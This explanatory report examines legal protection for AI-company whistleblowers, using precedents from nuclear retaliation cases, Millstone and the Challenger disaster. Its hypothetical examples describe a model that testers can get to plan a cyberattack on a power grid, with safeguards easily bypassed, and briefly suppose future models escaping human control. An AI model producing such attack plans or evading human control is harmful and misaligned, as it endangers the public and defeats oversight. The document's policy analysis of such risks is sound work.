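# Whistleblower protection for frontier AI employees and its precedents in nuclear power, spaceflight and finance

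## What does whistleblower protection do, and why did it miss most AI safety warnings?

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. US lawmakers have had to decide how far to extend this protection after disasters and scandals in nuclear power, spaceflight and corporate accounting. Since 2024 they have faced the same question about employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

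Outsiders see little of how these companies test their models. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones able to identify its risks. But most American whistleblower law protects reports of lawbreaking. When AI employees began to speak up in 2024, hardly any US law limited what their employers could build or release, so an employee could have a serious warning but no legal violation to report.

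Whistleblowers have reason to fear retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers it studied suffered retaliation, and that fear of retaliation discouraged speaking up in over 40 percent of the cases. The sample is small and leaves out people who stayed silent out of fear.

### Employment at will

American employment is at-will by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for no reason or for any reason that is not illegal. The employer may also cut pay, hours or benefits without notice. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), every state except Montana presumes at-will employment. Montana requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period. A contract can override the presumption, and union agreements usually do, but companies tend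 to negotiate individual contracts only with senior staff.

An engineer who is fired for telling her manager that a product is unsafe has no claim unless a specific rule forbids the dismissal. Sometimes she can rely on a rule made by judges, which bars employers from firing someone for a reason that violates "public policy", such as her refusal to commit perjury. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, count 44 states with such a rule, but add that courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation. Workers often cannot predict how a court will rule, even with a lawyer's help, so LawAI favors statutory protections in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

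### Retaliation, secrecy and rewards

Legislatures have three main tools for changing the default. The most common is an anti-retaliation provision, which forbids an employer to punish a worker for a protected disclosure and gives the worker a remedy. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields because of its subject, who makes it and who receives it. The remedy addresses the punishment but not the hazard. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under about two dozen federal statutes, and its manual gives the example of a roofer who is suspended after reporting missing fall protection. The whistleblower complaint covers only the suspension, and the missing fall protection has to be dealt with separately even if the roofer wins.

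Secrecy contracts need a separate remedy, because a company can use them to silence people without firing anyone. Technology firms commonly ask staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, and some have added non-disparagement agreements, in which workers promise not to criticise the company and sometimes stand to lose pay or shares if they do. A court might refuse to enforce such a promise against a genuine whistleblower, but workers cannot count on that, and LawAI points out that even an unenforceable agreement can frighten people into silence. Some statutes therefore bar any agreement from waiving the right to report. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, goes further and brings charges against companies whose agreements make no exception for reports to it. A separate federal statute grants immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a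 government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law.

The remaining tool is a financial reward. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), observes that some statutes give whistleblowers only a right to sue over retaliation, while others add a reward. The best-known example is the SEC's programme, which had awarded more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025, according to Bullock and Arnold. A reward can make up for a ruined career where back pay may not. But it depends on a successful enforcement action, so it does not help someone whose information is alarming but reveals no offence. AI companies could also cite a very generous programme as a reason to resist audits, as *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* warns.

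### What a worker has to prove

A retaliation claim has four parts. The worker must have made a protected disclosure, the employer must have known or suspected it, the employer must have punished the worker, and the disclosure must have helped cause the punishment.

An invented case shows how they fit together. Maria inspects signals for a railway. She has arrived late three times this quarter and has a written warning for it. In May she tells her supervisor that a signal is faulty. Two weeks later the railway fires her, citing lateness.

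Maria's report can qualify even if the signal turns out to be sound. The usual standard is reasonable belief, which protects a whistleblower who is wrong as long as a sensible person with the same knowledge could have believed the report. Her employer's knowledge is easy to show because she told her supervisor directly. If she had reported anonymously to a regulator, it would be enough that the railway suspected her, and OSHA allows investigators to infer that suspicion. Its manual gives the example of a complaint about the only lathe in a plant, which only one employee operates. Punishment covers any action that could dissuade a reasonable employee from reporting, including dismissal, demotion, a worse assignment, blacklisting and threats.

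Causation is the hardest part of Maria's case because she really was late. Railway workers are covered by the contributing-factor test, which at least a dozen federal statutes use. Under this test, Maria need only show that her report played some part in the decision to fire her, not that it was the main reason or that the complaint about lateness was a sham. The short gap between her report and her dismissal helps her, as would an email in which the supervisor complained about the report. The railway must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. OSHA explains that phrase as "highly probable or reasonably certain". The railway will probably win if its records show that it dismisses every inspector after a third late arrival, but it will probably lose if two colleagues with worse attendance records still have their jobs.

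The burden of proof can decide the case. Suppose a judge thinks it 60 percent likely that the railway would have fired Maria even without her report. (Courts do not use such numbers.) She wins under the contributing-factor test, because the railway must show that this was highly probable, and 60 percent falls well short. On the same evidence, she would lose under the general workplace-safety statute, which has a stricter "but-for" test: the worker must show that the dismissal would not have happened without the report. She would also lose under six environmental statutes, which require the report to have been a substantial factor in the decision. Under those statutes, the employer is not liable if it more likely than not would have acted the same way.

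In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), a case brought by a bank researcher under a securities statute, the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a whistleblower does not have to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning something like hostility. A supervisor who bore Maria no grudge but found the team easier to run without her reports would still have broken the law.

Courts disagree about how much an employee's report must contribute to the employer's decision. The trial judge in Murray's case told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" that decision. A federal appeals court in New York rejected that wording in 2025. Murray's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) counted eight other appeals courts that accept it. UBS's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) replied that the wording would let a jury punish an employer when the report could have influenced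 the decision but did not. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). Courts in different parts of the country may therefore reach different results on the same facts.

### Four choices in every whistleblower law

Anyone drafting such a law has to decide who gets protection, for reporting what, to whom, and with what remedy.

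In AI, protecting only employees leaves out others who may know a great deal, including outside firms that test models before release and contractors who do much of the surrounding work. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) propose covering both groups, along with former employees, job applicants and board members. They also raise a problem specific to safety staff, whose job is to find and report faults. Unless the law protects this "duty speech", an employer can argue that a tester who reported a dangerous result was doing her job, not whistleblowing.

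A whistleblower law can protect reports of violations of law, reports of danger, or both. Companies have a legitimate interest in limiting what the law covers, because protecting every disclosure about an advanced model would let a departing employee give the model's technical secrets to a competitor. Gantt, writing on the labour-law blog OnLabor, treats the balance between useful disclosure and trade secrets as one of the main difficulties of drafting.

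Part of the answer is to limit who may receive the report. Wilson and colleagues distinguish reports inside the company, reports to government and disclosure to the public, usually through the press. Ganz and Koch want strong protection for internal and government reports but do not recommend protecting public ones. They call protection for public reports unprecedented in the United States, which seems too strong. The statute for federal employees protects "any disclosure" of the right kind that secrecy rules do not prohibit, and a federal appeals court has treated a newspaper interview as a disclosure the statute could cover. The proposals for private-sector AI staff, though, mostly protect only internal and government reports.

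Remedies usually include the old job back, lost pay, or damages, but details such as filing deadlines determine whether a worker can use them. According to OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act*, a worker has 30 days to complain under the general workplace-safety statute. At AI companies, much of the pay is in equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, roughly half of it in equity. Courts would probably let a worker recover lost equity, but existing statutes do not mention it. A fired engineer whose visa depends on the job may have to leave the country before anyone hears her claim.

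### Dangerous but not illegal

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Aviation, railways, nuclear power, mining and food safety each have their own provisions, and securities law protects people who report fraud on investors. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Congress typically adds whistleblower protection when it sets standards for an industry, and it has set no standards for AI.

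The general safety statute covers nearly every workplace, but it concerns hazards at work, so it does not protect warnings about a model that endangers people elsewhere. *Termination guidance for employers*, a federal guide, makes the protection sound broader by listing retaliation for reporting "illegal or unsafe workplace practices" among the forbidden grounds for dismissal. Among the states, Illinois and New York protect reports of serious public danger. California, where most frontier companies have their headquarters, has a strong general statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, but it covers only reports that a law or regulation has been broken.

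Suppose an engineer in California tests a model before release and, with a little effort, gets it to plan a cyberattack that she believes would cripple a regional power grid. No rule forbids releasing the model, and the company releases it with safeguards she thinks an attacker could easily bypass. She confidentially sends her results to a federal agency. The company finds out and fires her, citing her report as the reason in the dismissal letter.

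The company clearly knew about her warning and punished her for it, but her claim still fails under the general California statute because she reported no violation. Trade-secret immunity and whistleblower rewards don't help her either, since the immunity requires a suspected violation of law and a reward requires an enforcement action. In the 2024 "right to warn" letter, current and former AI employees objected that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, has since covered some warnings of catastrophic danger from some employees.

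She would have had some arguments, but they are little help to someone deciding whether to risk her job. Bullock and Arnold, who discuss a similar case, think that after a disaster a prosecutor might stretch a broad criminal law to cover the company's conduct. If the company had also published false test results, she might call that a fraud on investors. But Wilson and colleagues point out that a company that made no public safety promises would have misled nobody, so its employees would have no fraud to report.

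She would be better protected if she worked in a federal laboratory. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that California's governor appointed, notes that public employees generally have stronger protection than private ones. The U.S. Code protects most federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if no one has broken a law. This protection does not cover employees of the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies.

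The Federal Circuit set out the phrase's limits in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her post after telling a reporter and a congressional aide that her force's budget put the public at risk. The board that hears federal employment disputes treated her remarks as a disagreement over policy. The court held that a policy dispute can also reveal a danger, and sent the case back. It said that protection depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it would come, and how bad it would be. A warning about harm that could arise only under "speculative or improbable conditions" is not protected. The court quoted a Senate report's example of the difference, in which the law protects a nuclear regulator's engineer who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an environmental official who complains that the agency does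 too little for the environment.

The grid engineer's report looks more like the one about the reactor, because it concerns a particular model and a result that someone else could try to reproduce, though the harm still depends on an attacker choosing to use it. A colleague who warned that the company's next generation of models might escape human control would have a much harder time supporting the claim, since experts disagree about both the likelihood and the date. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes this point about powerful AI generally, and describes a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. That standard would cover the colleague, but it would also cover many weaker worries, and a company would struggle to tell in advance which disclosures it had to tolerate.

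## What did the nuclear industry's retaliation cases establish?

Federal law has protected nuclear workers from retaliation since 1978, when Congress added section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act. That act had created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civil reactors. The section, now numbered 211, originally covered workers who started, testified in or assisted a proceeding under the nuclear safety laws, or who took part "in any other action to carry out the purposes" of those laws. It did not mention workers who reported a problem only to their employer.

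At a reactor under construction, though, reporting a fault usually meant telling the employer. NRC rules required builders to employ their own quality control inspectors, with enough authority and independence to identify problems. An inspector who found a bad weld filed a nonconformance report, and work could not resume until the company's engineers had resolved it. A diligent inspector could cause long delays and cost the builder a lot of money. In 1984 two federal appeals courts considered whether a builder could fire an inspector for filing such reports.

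### Reports to the employer

Robert Mackowiak inspected welds for a subcontractor at a plant in Richland, Washington. His managers praised his technical skill but disliked his attitude. When the main contractor ordered layoffs in January 1982, the union agreement called for dismissing the newest workers first if their abilities were about equal. Mackowiak's employer dismissed him ahead of inspectors with less seniority, arguing that his "attitudinal problems" made him inferior to them. His manager's examples of those problems included a written query from Mackowiak about possible falsification of records. NRC inspectors later found that the company was not complying with the rules in the area he had asked about.

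In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that the statute protected quality control inspectors who complained internally. The court reasoned that inspectors have a duty to enforce NRC regulations, so in a real sense everything they do takes place in an NRC proceeding. The company objected that it would have to keep "abrasive, insolent, and arrogant" inspectors. The court replied that the company could still dismiss inspectors for other reasons, but not for doing their jobs too well. This is an early answer to the "duty speech" problem that Ganz and Koch raise about AI safety testers, whose work includes reporting danger.

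The court sent Mackowiak's case back to the Labor Department, which hears retaliation complaints, because the department had not separated his protected complaints from the rest of his troublesome behaviour. For example, he had put a red tag on a tool store without authority while its attendant was away, and the court thought the law probably did not protect that.

Six months later the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, reached the opposite result. Charles Atchison was a quality control inspector for Brown & Root, the main contractor at the Comanche Peak plant. He reported defects in welds he had not been assigned to inspect, and a later inspection confirmed some of them. He also drafted a report saying that inspectors working for the plant's owner were not properly qualified. A superior wrote that Atchison "refuses to limit his scope of responsibility", and Brown & Root fired him.

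The Labor Department's judge concluded that Brown & Root had fired Atchison for reports he made in good faith, and that its stated reasons were pretexts. She reached that conclusion despite finding that he had lied on his job application and refusing to believe anything he said without independent support. In *Brown & Root v. Donovan* (1984), the Fifth Circuit threw out his award because he had sent those reports only to his employer.

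The court reasoned that "any other action" came at the end of a list of legal proceedings, so it most naturally meant something similar, such as an official investigation. The judges also thought Congress had wanted to get information to the government. Company officers already had a legal duty to report violations to the NRC and faced penalties if they failed to. Finally, the court saw no limit to the Labor Department's interpretation, because nearly every decision at a nuclear company affects safety in some way. Under that interpretation, an engineer who lost an argument about a design could claim protection against any later discipline.

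Both courts compared the nuclear provision with the mine-safety law on which Congress had modelled it. The Ninth Circuit noted that judges had already interpreted the mining provision to cover internal complaints. The Fifth Circuit pointed out that, by 1978, the mining law explicitly mentioned complaints to the mine operator, while the nuclear law did not. On the wording alone, the Fifth Circuit had the stronger case. But its decision gave a cautious inspector in Texas a reason to report a faulty weld to the government before telling the people who could fix it.

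### The 1992 amendments

Congress settled the dispute in October 1992 by protecting any employee who "notified his employer of an alleged violation" of the nuclear laws. It also protected workers who testified before Congress and those who refused to take part in an unlawful practice, provided they had told the employer what was unlawful about it. The change went further than *Mackowiak*, which had concerned quality control inspectors. It also partly addressed the Fifth Circuit's concern, since an employee had to report a violation, not merely disagree about safety.

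It is still hard to tell which internal objections are protected. David Sanders, a maintenance manager at a nuclear plant, objected to the severity rating that colleagues had given a problem in an internal report, and claimed that the company fired him for it. Proskauer's *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2016) recounts that the Ninth Circuit, which had protected Mackowiak, rejected Sanders's claim. The court held that his single expression of a difference of opinion was not protected activity.

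The other amendments addressed problems workers had faced in bringing claims. Congress gave them 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, up from 30. It also extended the law to many Department of Energy contractors after a court dismissed a case from Hanford, a federal nuclear site in Washington State. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992) quotes an estimate that this extension protected tens of thousands more people at nuclear weapons plants.

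In 1992, Congress also adopted the contributing-factor test. A worker now has to show only that the report contributed to the employer's decision, not that it was a motivating factor. The employer can still escape liability if it would have done the same thing anyway, but it must prove this by clear and convincing evidence instead of showing that it was more likely than not.

In return, employers got a way to stop weak complaints early. The Labor Department must dismiss a complaint without investigating unless the worker makes an initial showing that the report contributed to the punishment. It must also drop the investigation if the employer proves its defence at that stage. William Ford, a Michigan congressman who explained the changes to the House, said the initial showing was meant to reduce frivolous claims.

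Delay was another problem. The statute requires the Labor Department to investigate within 30 days and issue an order within 90. Ford described a constituent, Carolyn Larry, who waited about five years after a judge had recommended a ruling in her favour. The amendments require the department to order a worker's reinstatement and back pay as soon as a judge recommends it, before the final decision. Under a provision Congress added to the U.S. Code in 2005, a worker can also take the case to federal court if the department has not decided it within a year, unless the worker caused the delay in bad faith.

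None of this helped people whose claims were already under way. Joseph Macktal had a claim against Brown & Root, the company that fired Atchison. In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993), the labor secretary refused to approve a settlement that restricted him, so his case continued. He got a hearing in 1996, more than ten years after filing. Because the old law still applied, the judge disregarded his internal complaints, and in 1999 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his claim.

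### Compensation and penalties

Section 211 is mainly a remedy for the worker. The Labor Department can order the employer to reinstate her with back pay and to pay damages and legal costs. A separate NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids the same kind of retaliation but penalizes the company. The commission can fine a company that breaks the rule, or suspend, revoke or deny its licence (Code of Federal Regulations, *Employee protection*, 2011).

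The Labor Department and the NRC have different reasons to act. Back pay may be enough to settle a dispute between one engineer and her employer, but colleagues who saw the company punish her may still be afraid to raise concerns. In *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*, the NRC lists preventing this "chilling effect" among the goals of its enforcement policy. The NRC holds that it can penalise a company even if the Labor Department has not found retaliation. The Labor Department's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* describes the agencies' powers as "complementary, yet independent".

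The NRC often follows the Labor Department's lead. For example, it called in Florida Power and Light and Bechtel Construction to discuss two retaliation cases that the labor secretary had recently decided (NRC, *Enforcement Conference*, 1993). It can also pursue managers personally. According to the newsletter *Nuclear Employer Alert*, the commission fined Florida Power and Light in a later case and cited one of its vice-presidents for cancelling the assignment of a contract worker who had entered a concern into the plant's system for correcting problems. A 2007 rule made clear that the NRC could also fine contractors that held no licence (NRC, 2007).

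The NRC's rule also bars any employment agreement or settlement that would discourage a worker from raising a concern with the commission or the employer.

### How the commission handles a report

A worker can take a concern to an NRC inspector, a regional office or a telephone hotline. The NRC calls the concern an allegation until someone has established whether it is true. A panel of NRC managers decides how to respond. They may send inspectors, ask the company to investigate and report back, or refer suspected deliberate wrongdoing, including retaliation, to the NRC's Office of Investigations. NRC staff then write to the worker with the outcome.

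When the NRC asks a company to investigate a complaint, it saves its own time but may reveal who complained if only a few people knew about the problem. Contact with inspectors can also reveal who complained. Mackowiak and his wife, who worked for the same company, met NRC inspectors at their home in September 1981. Soon afterwards, the company's quality assurance manager asked an inspector whether Mackowiak was involved in the allegations, and the inspector said he was. On the day the NRC discussed its findings with the company, Mackowiak received a written warning about his attitude.

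An investigation has to determine both whether the company mistreated the worker and whether the plant is safe, and the two answers can differ. In *Catawba Nuclear Station* (1984), Ben Hayes, who directed the Office of Investigations, reported on complaints from welding inspectors at the South Carolina plant. His staff interviewed 33 people, confirmed several incidents of harassment, and doubted that the company's response would prevent more. But everyone they interviewed denied knowing of any unreported defective work, and Hayes found no sign that harassment had led an inspector to accept a bad weld. His office closed the matter.

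The 1992 amendments require the NRC to judge a reported hazard separately from the worker's retaliation claim. The NRC may not delay dealing with a serious hazard because her claim is pending, and if she loses, it may not treat the loss as evidence that the hazard does not exist. Atchison's case shows the value of this rule, since some of the welds he reported were defective even though he had lied about his qualifications.

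### Millstone

The most serious test of the system came at Millstone, a three-reactor station on the Connecticut shore. George Galatis, an engineer at its owner, Northeast Utilities, began working on the oldest reactor, Millstone 1, in March 1992. Fuel remains very hot after a reactor shuts down, so operators move it into a deep pool of water to cool. TIME's *Nuclear Warriors*, a March 1996 cover story, reported that federal guidelines required some older plants to move only a third of the fuel at a time under normal conditions. Galatis found that operators at Millstone 1 routinely moved all of it, which was supposed to be an emergency procedure. They also broke a rule that the fuel must first cool for 250 hours. A fellow engineer told him the plant had been moving full loads since the early 1970s.

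Galatis then checked the safety analysis, which was supposed to show that the plant could keep the pool cool if its most important cooling system failed. TIME reported that the company had instead analysed the loss of a much less critical system, and that the NRC had not noticed. Galatis feared that the backup systems might not be able to cool a full load.

In January 1993 Galatis raised the problem with the company's director of nuclear licensing and asked for an outside consultant. By October he was writing to the head of the nuclear division. Eric DeBarba, a vice-president, later told TIME that Galatis's calculations were too conservative and that staff would have had plenty of time to correct any problem before it became a crisis. DeBarba called the dispute a legitimate difference of professional opinion and cited a 1977 NRC statement that allowed full loads when "necessary or desirable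 for operational considerations".

Galatis had reason to be nervous about raising his concerns further. About two dozen Millstone employees had claimed in recent years that the company fired or demoted them for raising safety concerns, TIME reported, and the NRC had fined the company in two of those cases. One involved Paul Blanch, whom a trade journal had recently named engineer of the year and who was harassed after he found that some safety instruments did not work properly.

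Galatis found safety reports showing that NRC inspectors at the plant and officials at headquarters had known about the full loads since at least 1987. According to TIME, he also found a draft NRC inspection report on the pool in the company's files. He suspected that officials were coaching the company through its next refuelling. An NRC spokeswoman, quoted in TIME, later conceded, "We could have stopped them earlier."

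In August 1995 Galatis petitioned the NRC to act against the company. That December, before the cover story appeared, the commission began reviewing how it and the company had handled Millstone workers' concerns. The article then made the case a national scandal, and by the end of March 1996 all three reactors were shut.

That autumn, the review group concluded that Millstone had for years not tolerated dissenting views, and that this had led to repeated retaliation (NRC, 1996). The company's own staff had identified many of the underlying problems as early as 1991. The group found that most of the workers' concerns had little safety significance, but many involved potentially important problems with procedures or quality checks, and a few did affect safety. It also criticised the NRC, where some staff had regarded allegations as a burdensome distraction from more important work. They had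 underreacted to claims of retaliation and had poor methods for judging whether workers felt free to speak.

The commission had by then asked companies, in a policy statement of May 1996, to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment". Workers should feel able to raise concerns with managers or the NRC without fear, and managers should review those concerns promptly, give them the right priority and tell the worker what they have decided. The policy is broader than the ban on retaliation, because a plant that punishes nobody can still fall short if workers have learned that managers ignore their concerns.

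The NRC turned this expectation into a requirement at Millstone with its *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's Implementation* (1996). Before it could restart any reactor, the company had to write a plan for handling safety concerns and preventing retaliation. It also had to hire an NRC-approved outside organisation to oversee how it carried out the plan. The organisation's members could not have been directly involved in the activities they would oversee. They would have free access to the site, survey employees, examine cases of alleged harassment and report to the company and the NRC at the same time. They also had to accept concerns from workers who did not want to approach the company or the NRC, and pass those concerns to the NRC.

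In August, the NRC (1996) had already ordered a separate outside check of the plant's technical repairs. It also set up a special office for Millstone and planned to assign about 30 staff to it for 18 to 24 months. It later proposed a $2.1 million fine, its largest up to then. Modern Power Systems' *NRC recommends $2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations* reported that the commission cited retaliation and the overloaded cooling pools.

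Galatis's complaint also had effects outside Connecticut. The NRC surveyed refuelling practices at other plants and found that nine sites, with fifteen reactors between them, had to change either their practices or the technical basis of their licences. Galatis was therefore right that his plant was not following its licence, and other plants had the same problem. The NRC judged the safety margins adequate, although they varied from plant to plant, which partly supports DeBarba on how dangerous the practice was.

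Millstone Unit 3 restarted in 1998, but Unit 1 never ran again. In *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1999), William Travers, the NRC's senior staff official, recommended ending the outside oversight of employee concerns, and the commissioners agreed. In the votes the NRC (1999) published, Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield cited both evidence that conditions had improved since Unit 3 restarted and the company's promise of further independent audits.

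### Licence, rules and regulator

The NRC could impose such detailed conditions on Millstone because nobody may run a reactor without a licence. Keeping three reactors shut cost the company far more than the fine did. AI companies need no licence to train or release a model in the United States, so a regulator that learned of retaliation at one could not withhold permission to do either.

Galatis could also point to rules. He could show that the plant was moving too much fuel too soon and relying on the wrong analysis, so he did not have to prove that the pool would boil. Section 211 protects reports of alleged violations, and it covers many hazards in practice because nuclear plants operate under many technical requirements. Without those requirements, his dispute with DeBarba would have been one engineer's calculation against another's. The California engineer in the earlier example, whose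 model planned an attack on a power grid, had a test result but no broken rule to cite.

Someone at the regulator must also be able to judge the report and be willing to act on it. The NRC had engineers who understood cooling pools, inspectors at the site and years of notice, but it tolerated the practice until Galatis forced it to act. In *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the NRC describes changes that cut its baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, which it attributes partly to the industry's improved performance. With fewer hours at the plants, its inspectors will depend more on workers to tell them where to look.

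## What protection did engineers gain after Challenger?

The law protecting nuclear workers from retaliation was more than seven years old when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the companies that built the shuttle had no equivalent protection.

Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters in segments, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints. On the evening before Challenger's launch, the company's engineers told NASA officials that the rings might not seal in the cold, and the company advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA officials pressed it to reconsider. Thiokol's managers then recommended launching, though Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, and some of his colleagues still objected. Allan McDonald, who managed the rocket motor project, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a vice-president signed it.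 The next day hot gas leaked through a joint and destroyed the shuttle.

President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers. Michigan Public (2021) recounts that McDonald spoke up from the auditorium at one of its hearings to say that Thiokol had sent NASA its advice in writing. Rogers asked him to come down to the floor and repeat it. Boisjoly gave a commission member a packet of his memos, which upset the company's lawyer. He recalls in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment* that company lawyers had told the witnesses to answer yes or no and volunteer nothing.

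### The transfers

In early May, McDonald and Boisjoly told the commission that Thiokol had moved them to jobs where they no longer dealt with NASA, which they considered a punishment. Ed Garrison, who ran the company's aerospace business, told two senators that it had not meant to punish them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*. The company's chairman, Charles Locke, had made that hard to believe by telling the Wall Street Journal that things would be different once the commission reported, because Thiokol did not pay people "to wander around the country gossiping with people".

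Locke also gave a milder explanation, which Boisjoly later put before a court. Locke said the witnesses were being "somewhat critical of NASA", so it seemed best for everyone to remove them from daily contact with the agency. Under today's contributing-factor test, that statement would be strong evidence for the engineers because it ties the transfers directly to the testimony.

The engineers had no such test to rely on, but they had support in Congress. More than 30 Democratic senators signed a letter of protest, and NASA's inspector general opened an investigation. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts congressman, introduced a resolution to bar Thiokol from NASA contracts until someone had determined what had happened to the whistleblowers, according to the Congressional Record Index's *Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1986).

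Thiokol relented, promoting McDonald to vice-president and putting him in charge of redesigning the joints, which worked when shuttle flights resumed in 1988 (WGCU, 2021). He stayed at the company until 2001. Boisjoly remembered the restoration as superficial, saying that McDonald at first got only his old job back while people who had kept quiet were promoted.

This rescue would be hard to repeat. Thiokol depended on NASA for the contract that Markey threatened, and the inquiry was national news. An engineer who loses her job for warning of an accident that never happens cannot expect the same public attention, or expect 30 senators to write to her employer.

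Boisjoly fared much worse than McDonald. From mid-March, he wrote, the company had kept him away from the main redesign work while telling him how important he was to it. Colleagues presented his technical material to NASA, sometimes after changing it without telling him. On the evening before the May hearing, Garrison scolded him for airing the company's dirty laundry through his memos. Some co-workers thought the testimony was hurting the company. Boisjoly stopped working in July 1986 and went on extended sick leave. He then received disability payments of 60 percent of his salary, limited to two years.

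### Why Boisjoly lost in court

Boisjoly sued Thiokol twice, once for himself and once on the government's behalf. No retaliation statute covered him, so he had to base his claims about how he was treated on laws made for other purposes. A federal judge in Utah rejected all the disputed claims before trial in *Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol, Inc.* (1988).

Boisjoly's personal suit included claims for defamation and for intentionally causing emotional distress. Judge Winder held that calling Boisjoly "impatient" was not defamatory, and that most of his other complaints about the company's remarks were too vague. The judge accepted that threatening an employee's job, discrediting him and removing him from an important position was undesirable. But for the distress claim, Utah law required conduct "beyond all possible bounds of decency", and he thought the company's conduct fell short of that.

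Boisjoly also argued that Thiokol had interfered with an investigation and retaliated against a witness, which federal criminal law forbids. Winder found no sign that Congress had meant to let witnesses sue for damages under those criminal statutes, so only the government could enforce them, by prosecuting. An anti-retaliation provision would have given Boisjoly the right to bring a case himself.

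The other suit relied on the False Claims Act, which lets a private citizen sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep a share of the money. Boisjoly alleged that Thiokol had sold NASA defective motors, falsely certified the launch as safe, and collected a $75 million bonus partly for its contribution to safety. Winder noted that Boisjoly himself had said in his complaint that NASA knew about the defects. Thiokol had been sharing worrying results about the joints since tests in the 1970s, so Winder saw no deception.

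The judge had a further reason for rejecting the claim about the launch certificate. The certificate gave an engineering judgement about flying in the cold, which he held was not a statement of fact that could be true or false. NASA had also heard the engineers' concerns before pressing the company to approve the launch, so their openness with NASA helped to defeat the fraud claim. An AI company could use both arguments if it told a government agency about a dangerous test result and then judged its model safe enough to release.

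### Changes at NASA

The commission recommended a safety office independent of the programmes it would oversee. NASA reported in 1987 that it had created a headquarters office for safety, reliability and quality, whose head reported directly to the administrator. The office would also audit NASA's centres and contractors. At its Marshall and Kennedy centres, NASA moved quality and reliability staff out of the engineering organisations and combined them with safety staff. It planned to increase its own workforce in these fields by about 24 percent in 1987 and expected a further rise of about 35 percent in 1988.

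NASA also set up a confidential channel, the NASA Safety Reporting System, for staff and contractors who thought the normal channels were not responding properly to a serious problem. It modelled the system on one that pilots and other aviation workers already used. Reports go to an independent agent. In instructions published later, NASA promises anonymity and asks workers to try local procedures first. The system originally covered the shuttle and now covers all NASA activities.

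NASA says that Challenger prompted these changes. *Space Shuttle Accident*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, concluded that NASA had met, or was working to meet, the intent of all 39 of the commission's recommendations it examined.

The reporting system could help an engineer who notices a hazard months before a flight but fears her manager. It would have done little for Boisjoly, because reporters have to download a form and mail it, and Thiokol's engineers had only one evening before the launch. Anonymity also can't protect a witness at a public hearing, and Thiokol reassigned Boisjoly and McDonald because of what they told the commission.

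### The Whistleblower Protection Act

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, the best-known whistleblower law of the period, covers federal employees, so it would protect an engineer at NASA but not one at Thiokol. The Act let employees take retaliation cases to the federal employment board themselves instead of relying on the Office of Special Counsel, the agency responsible for protecting them. It also introduced the contributing-factor test, which Congress added to the nuclear law three years later.

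The legislative record suggests that Challenger did not prompt the Whistleblower Protection Act. Members had put bills of that name before both houses on 22 January 1986, six days before the accident, according to the Congressional Record Index's *Whistleblower Protection Act*. They wanted to repair a 1978 law that was not working. Clark (1987) reported in *Blowing the Whistle* that the employment board had accepted a whistleblower's defence only four times in eight years. Some 7,000 employees had sought help from the Office of Special Counsel in the Reagan years, but the office had gone to the board only twice to restore someone's job.

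On the 25th anniversary of the Whistleblower Protection Act, Senator Charles Grassley, who wrote it with Carl Levin, described its origins in *Whistleblower Protections* (2014). He traced it to Ernest Fitzgerald, whom the Air Force fired after he exposed $2.3 billion in cost overruns on a cargo plane, and to Chuck Spinney, who criticised the Pentagon's budget assumptions. He did not mention Challenger in this account. Congress passed a version in 1988, but it did not become law because Reagan did not sign it. George H.W. Bush signed its successor in April 1989 and referred in his *Statement Signing Whistleblower Protection Act 1989* to employees who report waste, fraud or abuse. Challenger may have won the bill some votes, but these accounts don't show that it did.

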